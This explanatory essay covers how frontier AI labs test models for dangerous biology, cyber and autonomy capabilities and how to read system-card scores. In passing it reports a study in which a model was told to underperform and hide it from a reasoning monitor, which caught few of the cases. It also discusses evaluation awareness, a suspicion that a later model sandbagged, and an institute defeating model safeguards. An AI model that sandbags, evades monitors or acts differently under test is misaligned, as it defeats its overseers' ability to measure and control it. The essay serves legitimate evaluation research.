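# How dangerous capabilities are tested in frontier AI, and what the published tests show

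## What these tests measure and what gets published

Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their day, test them for abilities that could help someone cause severe harm. They publish part of the results in a system card, a document released with the model. The tests cover four areas: biology and chemistry, cyber attacks, persuasion, and autonomy, meaning a model's ability to do AI research, or to copy itself and keep running, without human help. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy behind the company's testing, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.

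A typical biology item describes a virology laboratory scenario in detail, sometimes with a picture, and lists four to ten statements. The model has to pick every true statement and no false one. In a cyber item, the model gets the source code of a program with a known flaw and has to write an attack that works on a copy running elsewhere. It proves success by returning a "flag", a string it could only read by breaking in. In a persuasion test, a person often rates a political claim, discusses it with the model and rates it again. An autonomy item might give the model one of OpenAI's own research experiments, containing a real bug that delayed OpenAI's researchers by hours or days, and ask it to find the cause. The virology, hacking and debugging items all come from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, which OpenAI published in September 2026 with its new flagship model.

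Most of these are proxy tasks, safer or cheaper stand-ins for a dangerous one. A threat model connects the stand-in to the danger by stating who could cause which harm, by which steps, and where a model would help. OpenAI's threat model for biology is that novices mainly lack hands-on laboratory skill, including tacit skill that nobody writes down, so OpenAI tests models with troubleshooting questions. If novices fail for some other reason, a high score on those questions is weak evidence about the risk. According to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, written in 2026 by an intern at that Washington think tank, evaluators should name the actor, what the actor already has, the bottleneck the model weakens and the physical constraints that remain, none of which a percentage score provides on its own.

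### Can do, tends to do, gets away with

A capability test measures what a model can do when it tries. System cards also report alignment tests, which measure what the model tends to do when nobody has asked for harm, and safeguard tests, which measure what a user can still get from it with the developer's refusals, filters and account bans in place. Any combination of results is possible. CSIS points out that a model that obediently helps a criminal is dangerous without being misaligned, and that a misaligned model may be too weak to do much harm.

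OpenAI's tests of Astra measured both what the model can do and what it tends to do, and a reader could easily confuse the two. To test ability, OpenAI told Astra to get questions wrong on purpose and hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of them for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Two other results concern tendency. When OpenAI only mentioned that a monitor was watching, the monitor did about as well as when Astra didn't know about it. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Evaluation awareness could distort the tendency results, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere.

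Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares the model's overall capability with that of an earlier model and gives a judgement on alignment risk in the same summary paragraph. Combining them is reasonable because a decision to release must take everything into account. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a review at each stage, from training to release, of whether the combined protections are enough for what the model can do and access. But a reader who wants to know whether the model itself became more dangerous needs to see the capability result separately.

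A single score can reflect both what a model knows and what it refuses to answer. OpenAI has a set of 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit laboratory knowledge, with an indicative threshold of 80%, the score it treats as a sign that a model may have reached a dangerous level. Astra scored 63.33%, but it refused many of the questions. Counting every refusal as a correct answer gives a refusal-adjusted score of 90%, which is above the threshold. If each question was asked once, Astra answered 38 correctly, refused 16 and got 6 wrong. Excluding the refusals gives 38 out of 44, or 86%, so Astra is above the threshold even without the generous assumption that every refusal was correct.

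Evaluators can also avoid the problem by testing a helpful-only model, a version trained to refuse little or nothing. This version does not always score higher. On a test of predicting how mutations change a human protein, Astra's helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary version scored 0.40. Elicitation is everything done to bring out a model's best performance (prompts, tools, computing time, extra training). Evaluators can always try more of it, so OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound on what the model can do.

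### The formats

Question sets are easy to run but take a fair amount of work to write. For one of them, TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI had PhD scientists write out 52 procedures they had used in the laboratory and compose three questions on each. Twelve other experts then took the test. The 80th-percentile expert scored 36.4%, and Astra scored 48.44%. This shows that Astra can diagnose a described error better than most specialists can, but not whether a beginner could act on the diagnosis in the laboratory. Question sets also become less useful over time because of contamination and saturation. Contamination happens when a model has seen the questions or answers in training, so evaluators keep held-out tests that they never publish. Saturation happens when models score so high that the test no longer distinguishes between them.

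A longer written task is closer to real work. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK government's AI Security Institute asks models to write complete laboratory protocols and has a second model grade them from 1 to 10. A grade below 5 means that an essential part is missing. The institute tried selected protocols in a real laboratory to check that the grades were valid.

In agent tasks, the model works with tools over many steps, and a program checks the outcome. Grading takes little computing, but running the tests can take a lot. One of OpenAI's AI research tests gives the model a high-end processor for five hours for each of 12 combinations of a small model and a target, so a single pass takes 60 processor-hours. Scoring rules also vary. ExploitGym, a public set of 869 hacking challenges, gives no credit for partial progress, while ExploitBench, another public set, credits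 up to 16 intermediate steps. Some results are reported as pass@k, the share of tasks a model solves at least once in k attempts. This can be much higher than the model's average success rate, and it is more relevant to an attacker who can retry. On ten long attack scenarios from Irregular, a private security laboratory, Astra solved nine at least once, with an average success rate of 59%.

A cyber range is a larger agent task in which the model has to carry an attack through many stages on a simulated computer network. It can show whether the model can combine separate skills to carry out an operation. But somebody has to build the network, and with only a few scenarios, one success changes the score a lot.

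None of these formats measures what a person gains from the model, so evaluators also run uplift trials, which compare people who work with a model against people who work without it. In one, the UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). An odds ratio is not a ratio of success rates. If 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of about 54% in the group with the model. Writing a feasible protocol also doesn't show that a person could carry it out. CSIS discusses this result alongside a laboratory trial with 153 participants, which found no significant effect of AI on completing a multi-stage task. That trial used models from mid-2025. Outdated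 models are a persistent problem with uplift trials, because recruiting and training people takes so long that the developer has already replaced the model by the time there are results.

Red-teaming is open-ended probing, by experts or automated attackers, for harmful abilities or weak safeguards. It can find problems that no fixed test would cover. The UK institute has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested. In a related exercise, OpenAI's specialists had Astra try to attack a widely used browser and supervised it without giving it any ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a build that turned out to lack some protections, and after 12 more it had one on the official release. A success like this shows that such an attack is possible, whereas a failure would have been much weaker evidence because another week or another prompt might have changed the result.

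### Who tests, and what outsiders see

Developers do most of the testing. They have the best access to the models and an obvious interest in the results. Governments also have their own testing bodies. The most prominent, the UK AI Security Institute, has tested models since November 2023. Private evaluators include METR, a non-profit known for measuring a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. SecureBio, also a non-profit, works on catastrophic biological risk, and Irregular works on cyber offence and defence.

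Outside testers depend on what the developer gives them. SecureBio tested Astra before release, including a helpful-only version, with OpenAI's filters switched off. The UK institute did not complete its agent tests of whether Astra could evade monitoring, and it says limited testing time reduced the depth of its analysis. Most readers see the outside results as a few paragraphs in the developer's own card.

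An evaluator's test suite is all the tests it uses for one area. Outsiders see only part of it, in varying detail. Four of the six automated cyber benchmarks in the Astra card are public, so anyone can study what they contain. Anthropic reports results on two of them, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, for its Claude Mythos 5.1, so the two companies' results might be comparable. For other tests, evaluators publish only a description and a score. OpenAI's Sandbox Bench has 22 challenges built on software that OpenAI does not name, because all but one of the flaws were still unknown to the public. OpenAI has not published the detailed attack scenarios behind its biological safeguards, which only selected third parties have seen. The UK AI Security Institute also withholds the details of its high-risk tasks. It describes the tasks behind its headline chart as "representative subsets of our full suite",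 but outsiders cannot check whether they are representative without seeing the rest.

When reading a system card, it helps to check which tests bear on the verdict. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates tests that inform a given threshold from "additional informational assessments". It also helps to check the change log. OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores 19 days after publication because it had misconfigured the test.

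### The thresholds

A threshold is a capability level at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI requires them before release for a model that reaches High, and also during development for one that reaches Critical. Under its policy, Anthropic assesses chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and high-stakes misalignment, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8. Its two levels for these weapons are CB-1 and CB-2. Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels" in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version). Words in quotation marks in the table are the developer's, and the rest is paraphrase.

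| Developer and level | Area | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Biology and chemistry | Give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "novice" actors, compared with the tools of 2021, so that they can create "known biological or chemical threats" |
| OpenAI, Critical | Biology and chemistry | Enable an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or, connected to equipment, complete the whole making of a regulated or novel biological threat unaided |
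| OpenAI, High | Cyber | Remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the finding and exploiting of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" |
| OpenAI, Critical | Cyber | Develop, unaided, working attacks on unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems", or carry out "end-to-end novel strategies" against hardened targets from a high-level goal |
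| OpenAI, High | AI research | Match the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | AI research | Improve itself recursively, shown by a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or by a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Biology and chemistry | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known weapons |
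| Anthropic, CB-2 | Biology and chemistry | Stand in for world-leading specialists in developing novel weapons from start to finish |
| Anthropic, AI research | AI research | Speed up AI progress dramatically; the yardstick has been two years' progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, within one |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
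| Google DeepMind | Cyber | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Google DeepMind | Manipulation | Change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, with severe harm to be expected |
| Google DeepMind | AI research | Accelerate AI progress well beyond historical rates; at a separate level, automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |

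These levels correspond only roughly. OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1 both concern people with modest training and known weapons, but OpenAI measures against the tools available in 2021, so a model can count as High even if it adds nothing to what last year's models offered. CSIS recommends that evaluators compare a model with the tools an actor already has. That baseline changes over time and could lead to the opposite conclusion about the same model.

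The wording of capability thresholds also changes. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from a service that tracks changes in company documents, reports that Anthropic's CB-2 threshold used to centre on helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new version, which Anthropic treats as a clarification, refers to replacing a world-leading specialist. On its face, that demands much more of a model than assisting a team that already has experts. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025 and now handles it separately, according to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The first framework had a Critical level for persuasion. thezvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* quotes part of its definition, which refers to content "strong enough to convince almost anyone to take action". He found the case for removing persuasion unconvincing.

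More changes are likely. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the whole framework. Its models have reached several of the levels in the table. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reproduces the November ratings for GPT-6.2 Astra, which were Critical for cyber and High for biology and AI research.

### Early history

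Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, test whether the model could copy itself and gather resources. In these preliminary tests, it could not do so effectively. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) distinguishes tests for dangerous capabilities from tests for alignment. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., 2024) describes Google DeepMind's tests of the Gemini 1.0 models for persuasion and deception, cyber security, self-proliferation and reasoning about themselves. The paper reports early warning signs but no strong dangerous capabilities.

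## Choosing the tests

To choose a proxy task, evaluators start from a threat model and look for the bottleneck, the point where an attacker without help would most likely get stuck. Then they choose a task that needs the same skill and set an indicative threshold for it. Mistakes in the early steps affect the score. Evaluators replace the task when it stops giving useful information.

### From threat to task

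OpenAI published enough of its reasoning about GPT-6 Astra to follow the biology tests from start to finish. Its High threshold concerns novices who want to make known biological threats. A novice needs materials, a laboratory and the skill to use them. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (OpenAI, 2025) describes physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials as a barrier, though not an absolute one. A chatbot can't do much about access, but it might make up for a lack of hands-on skill, which OpenAI treats as a main bottleneck. If novices fail because they can't work out why their experiments go wrong, a model that can would help them. OpenAI therefore runs four question sets on troubleshooting and tacit knowledge.

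The Critical threshold covers experts who want to develop something new. Experts can already troubleshoot, so OpenAI looks for the bottleneck mainly in coming up with ideas and designing new pathogens. It asks models to predict the results of laboratory experiments, because the more direct test, building a pathogen that the model designed, would be reckless. The reasoning is that someone who can predict which variants will work needs fewer rounds of trial and error. For the three newest tests, scientists outside the company supplied unpublished results, so a model could not have learned the answers in training. One of these data sets covers 411 small changes to SHP2, a well-studied human protein. The model gets the measurements for about half of them and predicts the rest.

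Developers who worry about the same threat can choose quite different tasks. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, compared the tests of eight developers in 2025. Four used virology questions from SecureBio, but Google DeepMind used a version with a single right answer per question, and xAI used only the questions without pictures. Scores that two developers report on these questions may therefore not be comparable. Anthropic added longer tasks for agents. Meta said it had run tests but did not say how, and the comparison lists no biology tests for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

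### Where the pass marks come from

Each of the eight current biology tests in the Astra card has an indicative threshold.

| Test | What the model has to do | Threshold | Where the number came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Pick every true statement about a laboratory problem | 31% | 36 virologists, whose 78th percentile scored 30.8% |
| ProtocolQA | Say how to fix a common procedure that contains an error | 54% | 80th percentile of 19 PhD scientists |
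| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions that are obscure to outsiders | 80% | Score of the experts' most common answers |
| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnose an error in an unpublished procedure | 36.4% | 80th percentile of 12 PhD scientists |
| AAV packaging | Rank variants of a virus shell by how well they assemble | Rank correlation of 0.60 | Guidance from internal and outside experts |
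| SHP2 | Predict how mutations affect a human protein | R² of 0.60 | Internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts |
| Coronavirus cell entry | Predict which bat coronaviruses enter which mammals' cells | Composite score of 0.75 | Internal discussion and the same survey |
| Phage–plasmid evolution | Predict mutations in a virus that infects bacteria | Error score of 9.40 (lower is better) | A statistical baseline, internal discussion and the same survey |

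The virology mark has the clearest derivation. SecureBio recruited 36 virologists, who averaged 22.1%. The 78th percentile score was 30.8%, which OpenAI rounded to 31% as an estimate of the 80th percentile. The experts' scores are so low mostly because the marking gives no credit unless every statement in a question is judged correctly. On a question with six statements, someone who judges each one correctly 78% of the time, independently of the others, gets the whole question right only 22% of the time. At 82% per statement the score is 30%, and at 91% it is 57%, which is about what Astra scored. So a model can score nearly twice the mark by being moderately more reliable on each statement.

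The conditions under which experts are tested also affect how models compare with them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers another developer's model, reports that the human reference scores for SecureBio's tests come from subsets of questions matched to each expert's field. This favours the experts, since the model has to answer every question. But *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues, whereas a working scientist would usually ask someone about a failed experiment. Some of the expert groups are also very small. In a group of 12, the 80th percentile is roughly the third-best score, so recruiting one different person could change that score.

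The design tests have no expert score to use as a mark, and OpenAI says that setting one for the three newest tests is difficult. Its July 2026 card for GPT-5.6 gives some of the reasoning behind the marks for two older design tests. Biological projects have many steps and errors compound, so a model probably makes a real difference only once its success rate at each step is fairly high. The arithmetic supports this. A five-step project works 59% of the time if each step works 90% of the time, but only about 0.2% of the time if each step works 30% of the time. This is an argument for a high mark, but it doesn't produce a specific number, and one of the marks that OpenAI defended with it, after a survey of 20 experts, was 30%. A lot also depends on how easily somebody can retry a failed step.

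The newer marks have the same weakness. Asking 14 experts is reasonable when nobody has better evidence, and OpenAI calls its approach preliminary, but the result is still an average of opinions on a question with almost no data. A reader would learn more from the spread of the 14 answers than from the final number. For example, if half of the experts would have put the SHP2 mark at 0.40, Astra has already reached it in their judgment.

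### What beating the experts implies

The argument for using expert percentiles is roughly that if a model diagnoses laboratory problems better than four out of five virologists, anyone with access to it can get better advice than most specialists would give, at any hour and for very little money. This is some reason to worry about what novices could do with the model's help.

But the test leaves out much of what a novice has to do. Each question comes with a detailed description of the problem, written by someone who knew which details matter. A novice might not realize that a detail is relevant, and so might never mention it. The novice then has to tell a good answer from a bad one and carry it out by hand.

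Zhang and colleagues gave novices hard biology questions and computer tasks. Some novices could choose among leading models from 2025, while others had only the internet. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The novices could therefore use much of the models' ability, but not all of it, since the models often scored higher on their own than the novices did with their help.

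All of that happened on a computer. The 153-person laboratory trial comes closer to OpenAI's threat model. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had novices spend up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that model the making of a virus, without instructions or help from other people. Half of them could use the leading models, with the safety filters off. Around that time, according to Zhang and colleagues, the leading model already outscored 94% of expert virologists on SecureBio's virology test. Yet only 4 of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet. In one of the harder tasks, the models often gave people the wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

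The models may still have helped. With nine successes in total, the trial could not have detected a moderate effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. Newer models may help more. But the trial shows that a model can beat nearly all the experts on a question set while novices who use it gain little in the laboratory, so a score above 31% can't replace a measurement of uplift.

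A score below the experts' mark also doesn't show that a model would give novices little help. Astra scored below that mark on ProtocolQA, and OpenAI counts this as the only High test whose threshold Astra did not reach. But a novice presumably knows far less than the 80th-percentile PhD scientist, so a model could score well below the mark and still teach the novice a great deal. The policy threshold is about how much novices gain, and to measure that, an evaluator needs novices' scores with and without the model.

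### Criteria that compete

An evaluator can test a given bottleneck with many different tasks. Ideally, the task would be close to the real threat, safe and cheap to run, free of contamination, and hard enough that models don't reach the maximum score. Improving a test in one of these ways usually makes it worse in another.

OpenAI rewrote ProtocolQA to make it more relevant. FutureHouse, a research organisation, had published it as a multiple-choice test, but a scientist with a failed experiment isn't given four possible answers. OpenAI turned 108 of the questions into open ones, which are harder and closer to real work but require a person or program to judge the free-text answers.

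The more closely a biology test matches a dangerous task, the stronger the case against running it. OpenAI acknowledges that its coronavirus test is less relevant than the design problem it stands in for. The laboratory work behind the test used existing proteins without new mutations, in viruses that could not reproduce. The *Beam Model Technical Report* notes that SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test also leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Agent tests pose a different risk because the model might do damage during the test. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind ran five tests from a public set of AI research tasks on Gemini 2.5 Pro and left out two because of security concerns about internet access.

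Developers choose tests partly for how cheap and easy they are to run. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on only 34 of the 40 tasks in CVE-Bench, a public test of attacks on web applications, because it had trouble getting the rest to work on its own systems. An older biology test had models design DNA sequences and used other software to predict how well the sequences would bind to certain proteins. This is much cheaper than making the DNA and measuring it, but a better score might only mean that the model has learned to reproduce the software's mistakes. OpenAI has now replaced this test with ones that use real laboratory results.

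Contamination is hardest to avoid in public tests. In ExploitBench, models attack known software flaws, which Astra may have read about in training. OpenAI therefore built its own version from flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. This works for only one generation of models, because a later model's training data may well include those flaws. In the meantime, outsiders can't check the test. To limit contamination in the SHP2 test, OpenAI gave the model about half the measurements and kept the well-studied mutations out of the half it had to predict. This also made the task narrower than real design work, but OpenAI argues that a low score on such a constrained task may indicate limited ability at that work.

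Evaluators can leave room to measure improvement by picking tasks that current models fail. After most of its older hacking challenges had become too easy, OpenAI assembled a new set of 63 that GPT-5.3-Codex rarely solved, even with a lot of computing power. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 96.7% on them, and OpenAI had retired the set by September. Choosing tasks this way exaggerates the next model's progress a little, because the earlier model will have failed some of them through bad luck.

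### Pathways without a test

The most serious objection to choosing tests this way is that an evaluator who tests a few bottlenecks learns nothing about threats that avoid them. Astra's card provides several examples. OpenAI concentrates on biology because biological threats could be more severe, and uses the biology results as indicators for chemical weapons too. Its tests could therefore miss a model that was unusually good at chemistry but ordinary at virology. OpenAI also names creative ideation as a bottleneck for experts, but all four of its current tests for Critical are about design. None of them covers the other route to Critical, in which a model completes the whole engineering process without a human.

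OpenAI accepts at least part of this objection and says it is working to cover additional risk pathways. By November 2026 it was developing four scenarios for a more detailed analysis of the Critical threshold in biology, according to the GPT-6.2 card as quoted by thezvi. Two outside experts had also judged GPT-6.2 Astra's ideas for threats and found them weak overall. Their judgment addresses a bottleneck that the automated tests leave out, though it is a different kind of evidence from a score.

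The usual reply to the objection is that proxies don't need to resemble an attack to give early warning, as long as the scores rise before the danger does. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" that it expects a model to cross before it reaches a critical level. The Future of Life Institute reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for help with cyber attacks but did not reach the critical level. OpenAI also takes a precaution by treating Astra as High in biology, and says that further laboratory studies might change the conclusion. In 2025, it argued that it would be unacceptable to wait and see whether a biological attack happens before deciding on safeguards.

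I think this reply works when a score is above the threshold. Models have mostly improved at many things together, so one that has become good at virology questions has probably improved at related tasks that nobody tested. If a high score is a false alarm, the main harm is that some legitimate biologists get refusals. The reply is much weaker when a score is below the threshold. OpenAI concluded that it did not have to treat Astra as Critical because none of the scores on the four design tests reached its threshold. That is safe only if these scores would rise before the model became dangerous by any route, including untested ones.

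In November, OpenAI's own biology tests showed little progress between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, while Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, ran different tests and found large improvements, as thezvi reports. SecureBio found both gains and losses. These differences might come from how the evaluators ran the model, or OpenAI's tests might have missed something.

### When to retire a test

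A test can be retired when no plausible result would change a decision. OpenAI had retired both the hacking challenges and CVE-Bench by the time it assessed Astra, because they tested for the High level in cyber, which earlier models had already reached. The open question was whether Astra was Critical. Another good reason to retire a test is that it turns out not to measure what it should. This happened with the DNA test, and with a protein test in which some versions of the model could infer from a variable's name how many answers were right.

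It is harder to judge whether TroubleshootingBench should be retired. OpenAI is considering it because it thinks the test may be approaching saturation, although Astra scored only 48.44%. This is apparently because scores have stopped rising. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.0%, which OpenAI noted at the time was below the older GPT-5.5. The remaining questions might have debatable answers, in which case the test can no longer measure improvement. Or the models might have stopped getting better at this kind of troubleshooting, which would be useful and reassuring to know. Astra's score may also be lower because it refused some questions that it might have got right. Somebody has to read the failed answers to tell these explanations apart.

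The decision also affects the evidence for OpenAI's verdict. Astra is above the mark on three of the four High tests, but OpenAI is considering retiring two of those three. That would leave Astra above the mark on the virology questions and below it on ProtocolQA.

When a developer stops using a test, readers can no longer use it to compare new models with old ones. OpenAI used VulnLMP, which had models look for flaws in widely used software over several days, to help decide whether GPT-5.6 Sol was Critical in cyber. Sol never produced a complete working attack, and OpenAI cited this as evidence against Critical. Two months later it retired VulnLMP and judged Astra to be Critical on the basis of other tests. That judgement may well be right, but outsiders can't see how Astra would have done on VulnLMP. Smaller changes can also make scores harder to compare. The virology set had 350 questions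 in July and 322 in September, with the mark still at 31%. If the missing questions were harder or easier than average, the two scores aren't quite comparable.

The remedy is to run old and new tests side by side for at least one generation. OpenAI mostly did this in biology. It reported Astra's results on the two retiring design tests one last time and gave Sol's scores on two of the three new ones. On SHP2, one of the new tests, Sol scored 0.30 and Astra 0.40, so readers can see some progress.

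Saturated tests may still be worth running, at least occasionally, because question sets cost little to run. A model that scores lower than its predecessors on a saturated test may be deliberately underperforming. thezvi suspected GPT-6.2 Astra of this, partly because its scores had fallen slightly on the High-level biology tests, which OpenAI was still running.

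## Running and scoring the tests

A model's score can change a lot with the conditions of the test. In an extreme case, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to work out, when the test software discarded its reasoning after every move. It scored 99.9% when the software let it keep that reasoning. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that the model was the same in both runs. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test for dangerous abilities, but evaluators make the same kinds of choices about test conditions when they test for those abilities.

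### Which model, with what

Developers save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and the one that an evaluator tests may differ from the one that customers get. SecureBio tested a pre-release checkpoint of Astra that still refused some questions, a helpful-only checkpoint, and two configurations with safeguards. Astra's virology score of 57.8% comes from the first of these. A helpful-only checkpoint shows roughly what somebody could get from the model after stealing it or defeating its refusals, while a configuration with safeguards is closer to what an ordinary customer could get.

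The training that makes a model helpful-only can also change its skills. Astra's helpful-only version did worse than the ordinary one on the SHP2 protein test, but slightly better on the coronavirus test (0.45 against 0.42) and on predicting how a virus evolves (an error of 12.58 against 13.13). For SHP2, OpenAI put the higher of the two scores in its results table, which is sensible when the aim is to find out what anyone could get the model to do.

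A model's score also depends on its tools and budget. The software around a model, called a scaffold or harness, gives it tools, stores its notes and controls when it gets another turn. The budget is usually a limit on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, or a setting for how long it reasons. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) describes how much the reasoning setting mattered for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's test of attacks on recent software flaws, the company first gave Sol's score as 5.5%, then as 11.5%. It later said that the higher figure reflected a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy, and that it might change the number back. The 5.5% figure is the right one for customers comparing products, but 11.5% is better evidence of what the model can do.

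OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact checkpoint, scaffold and run, so combining scores from different publications is risky. OpenAI's September launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the model 39.0% on the test of recent flaws. In November, Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 31.5% and its successor 53.5% on a test with a very similar description. If the test is the same, the successor improved by 22 points over Astra's November score, but by only 14.5 points over its September score. The test or its settings may have changed, so comparing scores within one publication is safer.

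### Why a score is a lower bound

A failed attempt is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, so OpenAI calls its results a lower bound. It says more prompting, extra training, longer runs and different scaffolds could raise them. The UK AI Security Institute took the same view after GPT-6.2 Astra completed the institute's hardest cyber range in all 12 attempts. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute said novel behaviour in the models it tested suggested their abilities exceeded what it had reported.

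Evaluators narrow the gap first by removing obstacles. The UK institute tested the models without the guardrails of the public versions, and OpenAI ran ExploitBench and ExploitGym without its production safeguards. Evaluators then increase the token budget. For ExploitGym, OpenAI plots the success rate against the number of tokens used, up to a cap. If the curve is still rising at the cap, the budget is limiting the score. Once the curve has flattened, more tokens probably won't help, although a different scaffold might. The cost of a run helps show whether the cap is realistic. A typical successful run on the UK range cost $168 in tokens, according to Engadget, and a serious attacker could pay for many of those.

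The Astra card describes its most generous test conditions in the supervised attacks on a browser and an operating system. OpenAI ran the model at its "Ultra" reasoning effort with web access and up to 64 subagents, which are copies of the model that work on parts of the problem. The result probably still understates what a skilled attacker could do with the model, because OpenAI's specialists could not suggest ideas.

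The term "lower bound" can lead readers to overestimate a model, though. It means that better elicitation could raise the score, but the score could already be too high for some other reason. For example, contamination may have inflated Astra's 100% on ExploitBench. A score on a proxy task also doesn't set a minimum for the harm a model could help cause, as the laboratory trial with novices showed.

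### How to count a refusal

Refusals also lower scores. OpenAI's refusal-adjusted score counts them as correct, whereas SecureBio excludes refused questions and reports the share correct among the rest. OpenAI doesn't use SecureBio's method, but the difference between its adjusted and plain scores is the share of questions refused, so we can calculate the SecureBio-style score by dividing the plain score by the share answered. The table below gives Astra's results on the four tests for the High threshold in biology, with this calculated score in the middle column.

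| Test | Refusals wrong | Refusals left out | Refusals right | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.78% | 60.2% | 63.11% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA | 41.36% | 43.1% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.33% | 86.4% | 90.00% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.44% | 57.0% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

The choice of rule changes the outcome only on the tacit-knowledge test. If Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and refused 16, it would have needed to get 10 of those 16 right, or 62.5%, to reach the threshold. Random guessing among the four options would have given it about 4 more right answers and a score of 70%. Astra was right on 86% of the questions it did answer, so it would have missed the threshold only if the refused questions were much harder for it than the rest.

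Leaving refused questions out of the score can skew it, because a model doesn't refuse at random. It presumably refuses the questions that look most dangerous, which may be harder or easier than average and probably bear most directly on the threat. Counting refusals as correct answers avoids this problem, but a model that refused everything would then score 100%. The more a developer trains a model to refuse, the less the adjusted score reflects what the model knows. Astra refused notably more than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes the very large jumps in some reported scores mostly to safety training.

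Refusals can also be hard to recognise. Astra sometimes gives a "safe completion", which answers part of the question and omits the rest. OpenAI uses automated probes to detect refusals, and the adjusted score is too low if a probe misses one and too high if it mistakes a vague wrong answer for one. Testing a helpful-only model would avoid most of these errors, but OpenAI reports helpful-only scores for Astra only on the Critical threshold tests. A helpful-only run on the 60 questions would cost little and would largely settle whether Astra passes.

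### How many attempts

For a model that succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance of failing k times in a row is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

The simplest way to predict pass@k from the success rate on a single attempt is to assume that the attempts are independent and that every task is equally hard.

Real results can differ greatly from the formula's predictions. SRE-Bench tests whether models can work out what 262 compiled programs do without seeing their source code. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in a single attempt. The formula predicts that it would solve 96% within four attempts (1 − 0.441^4), leaving about 10 tasks unsolved. It solved 68.7%, leaving 82 unsolved.

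The most likely explanation is that Sol's failures cluster on the same tasks. For example, if it had an 81% chance of success per attempt on 69% of the tasks and no chance on the others, its results would be almost exactly what OpenAI reported, and a hundred attempts would still leave it at about 69%. The real differences in difficulty are surely more gradual, but any such differences make the formula too optimistic, because many of the extra attempts go to tasks the model has already solved. OpenAI calls the four trials independent, and they may well be, in the sense that each starts afresh, but the formula also wrongly assumes that the tasks are equally hard.

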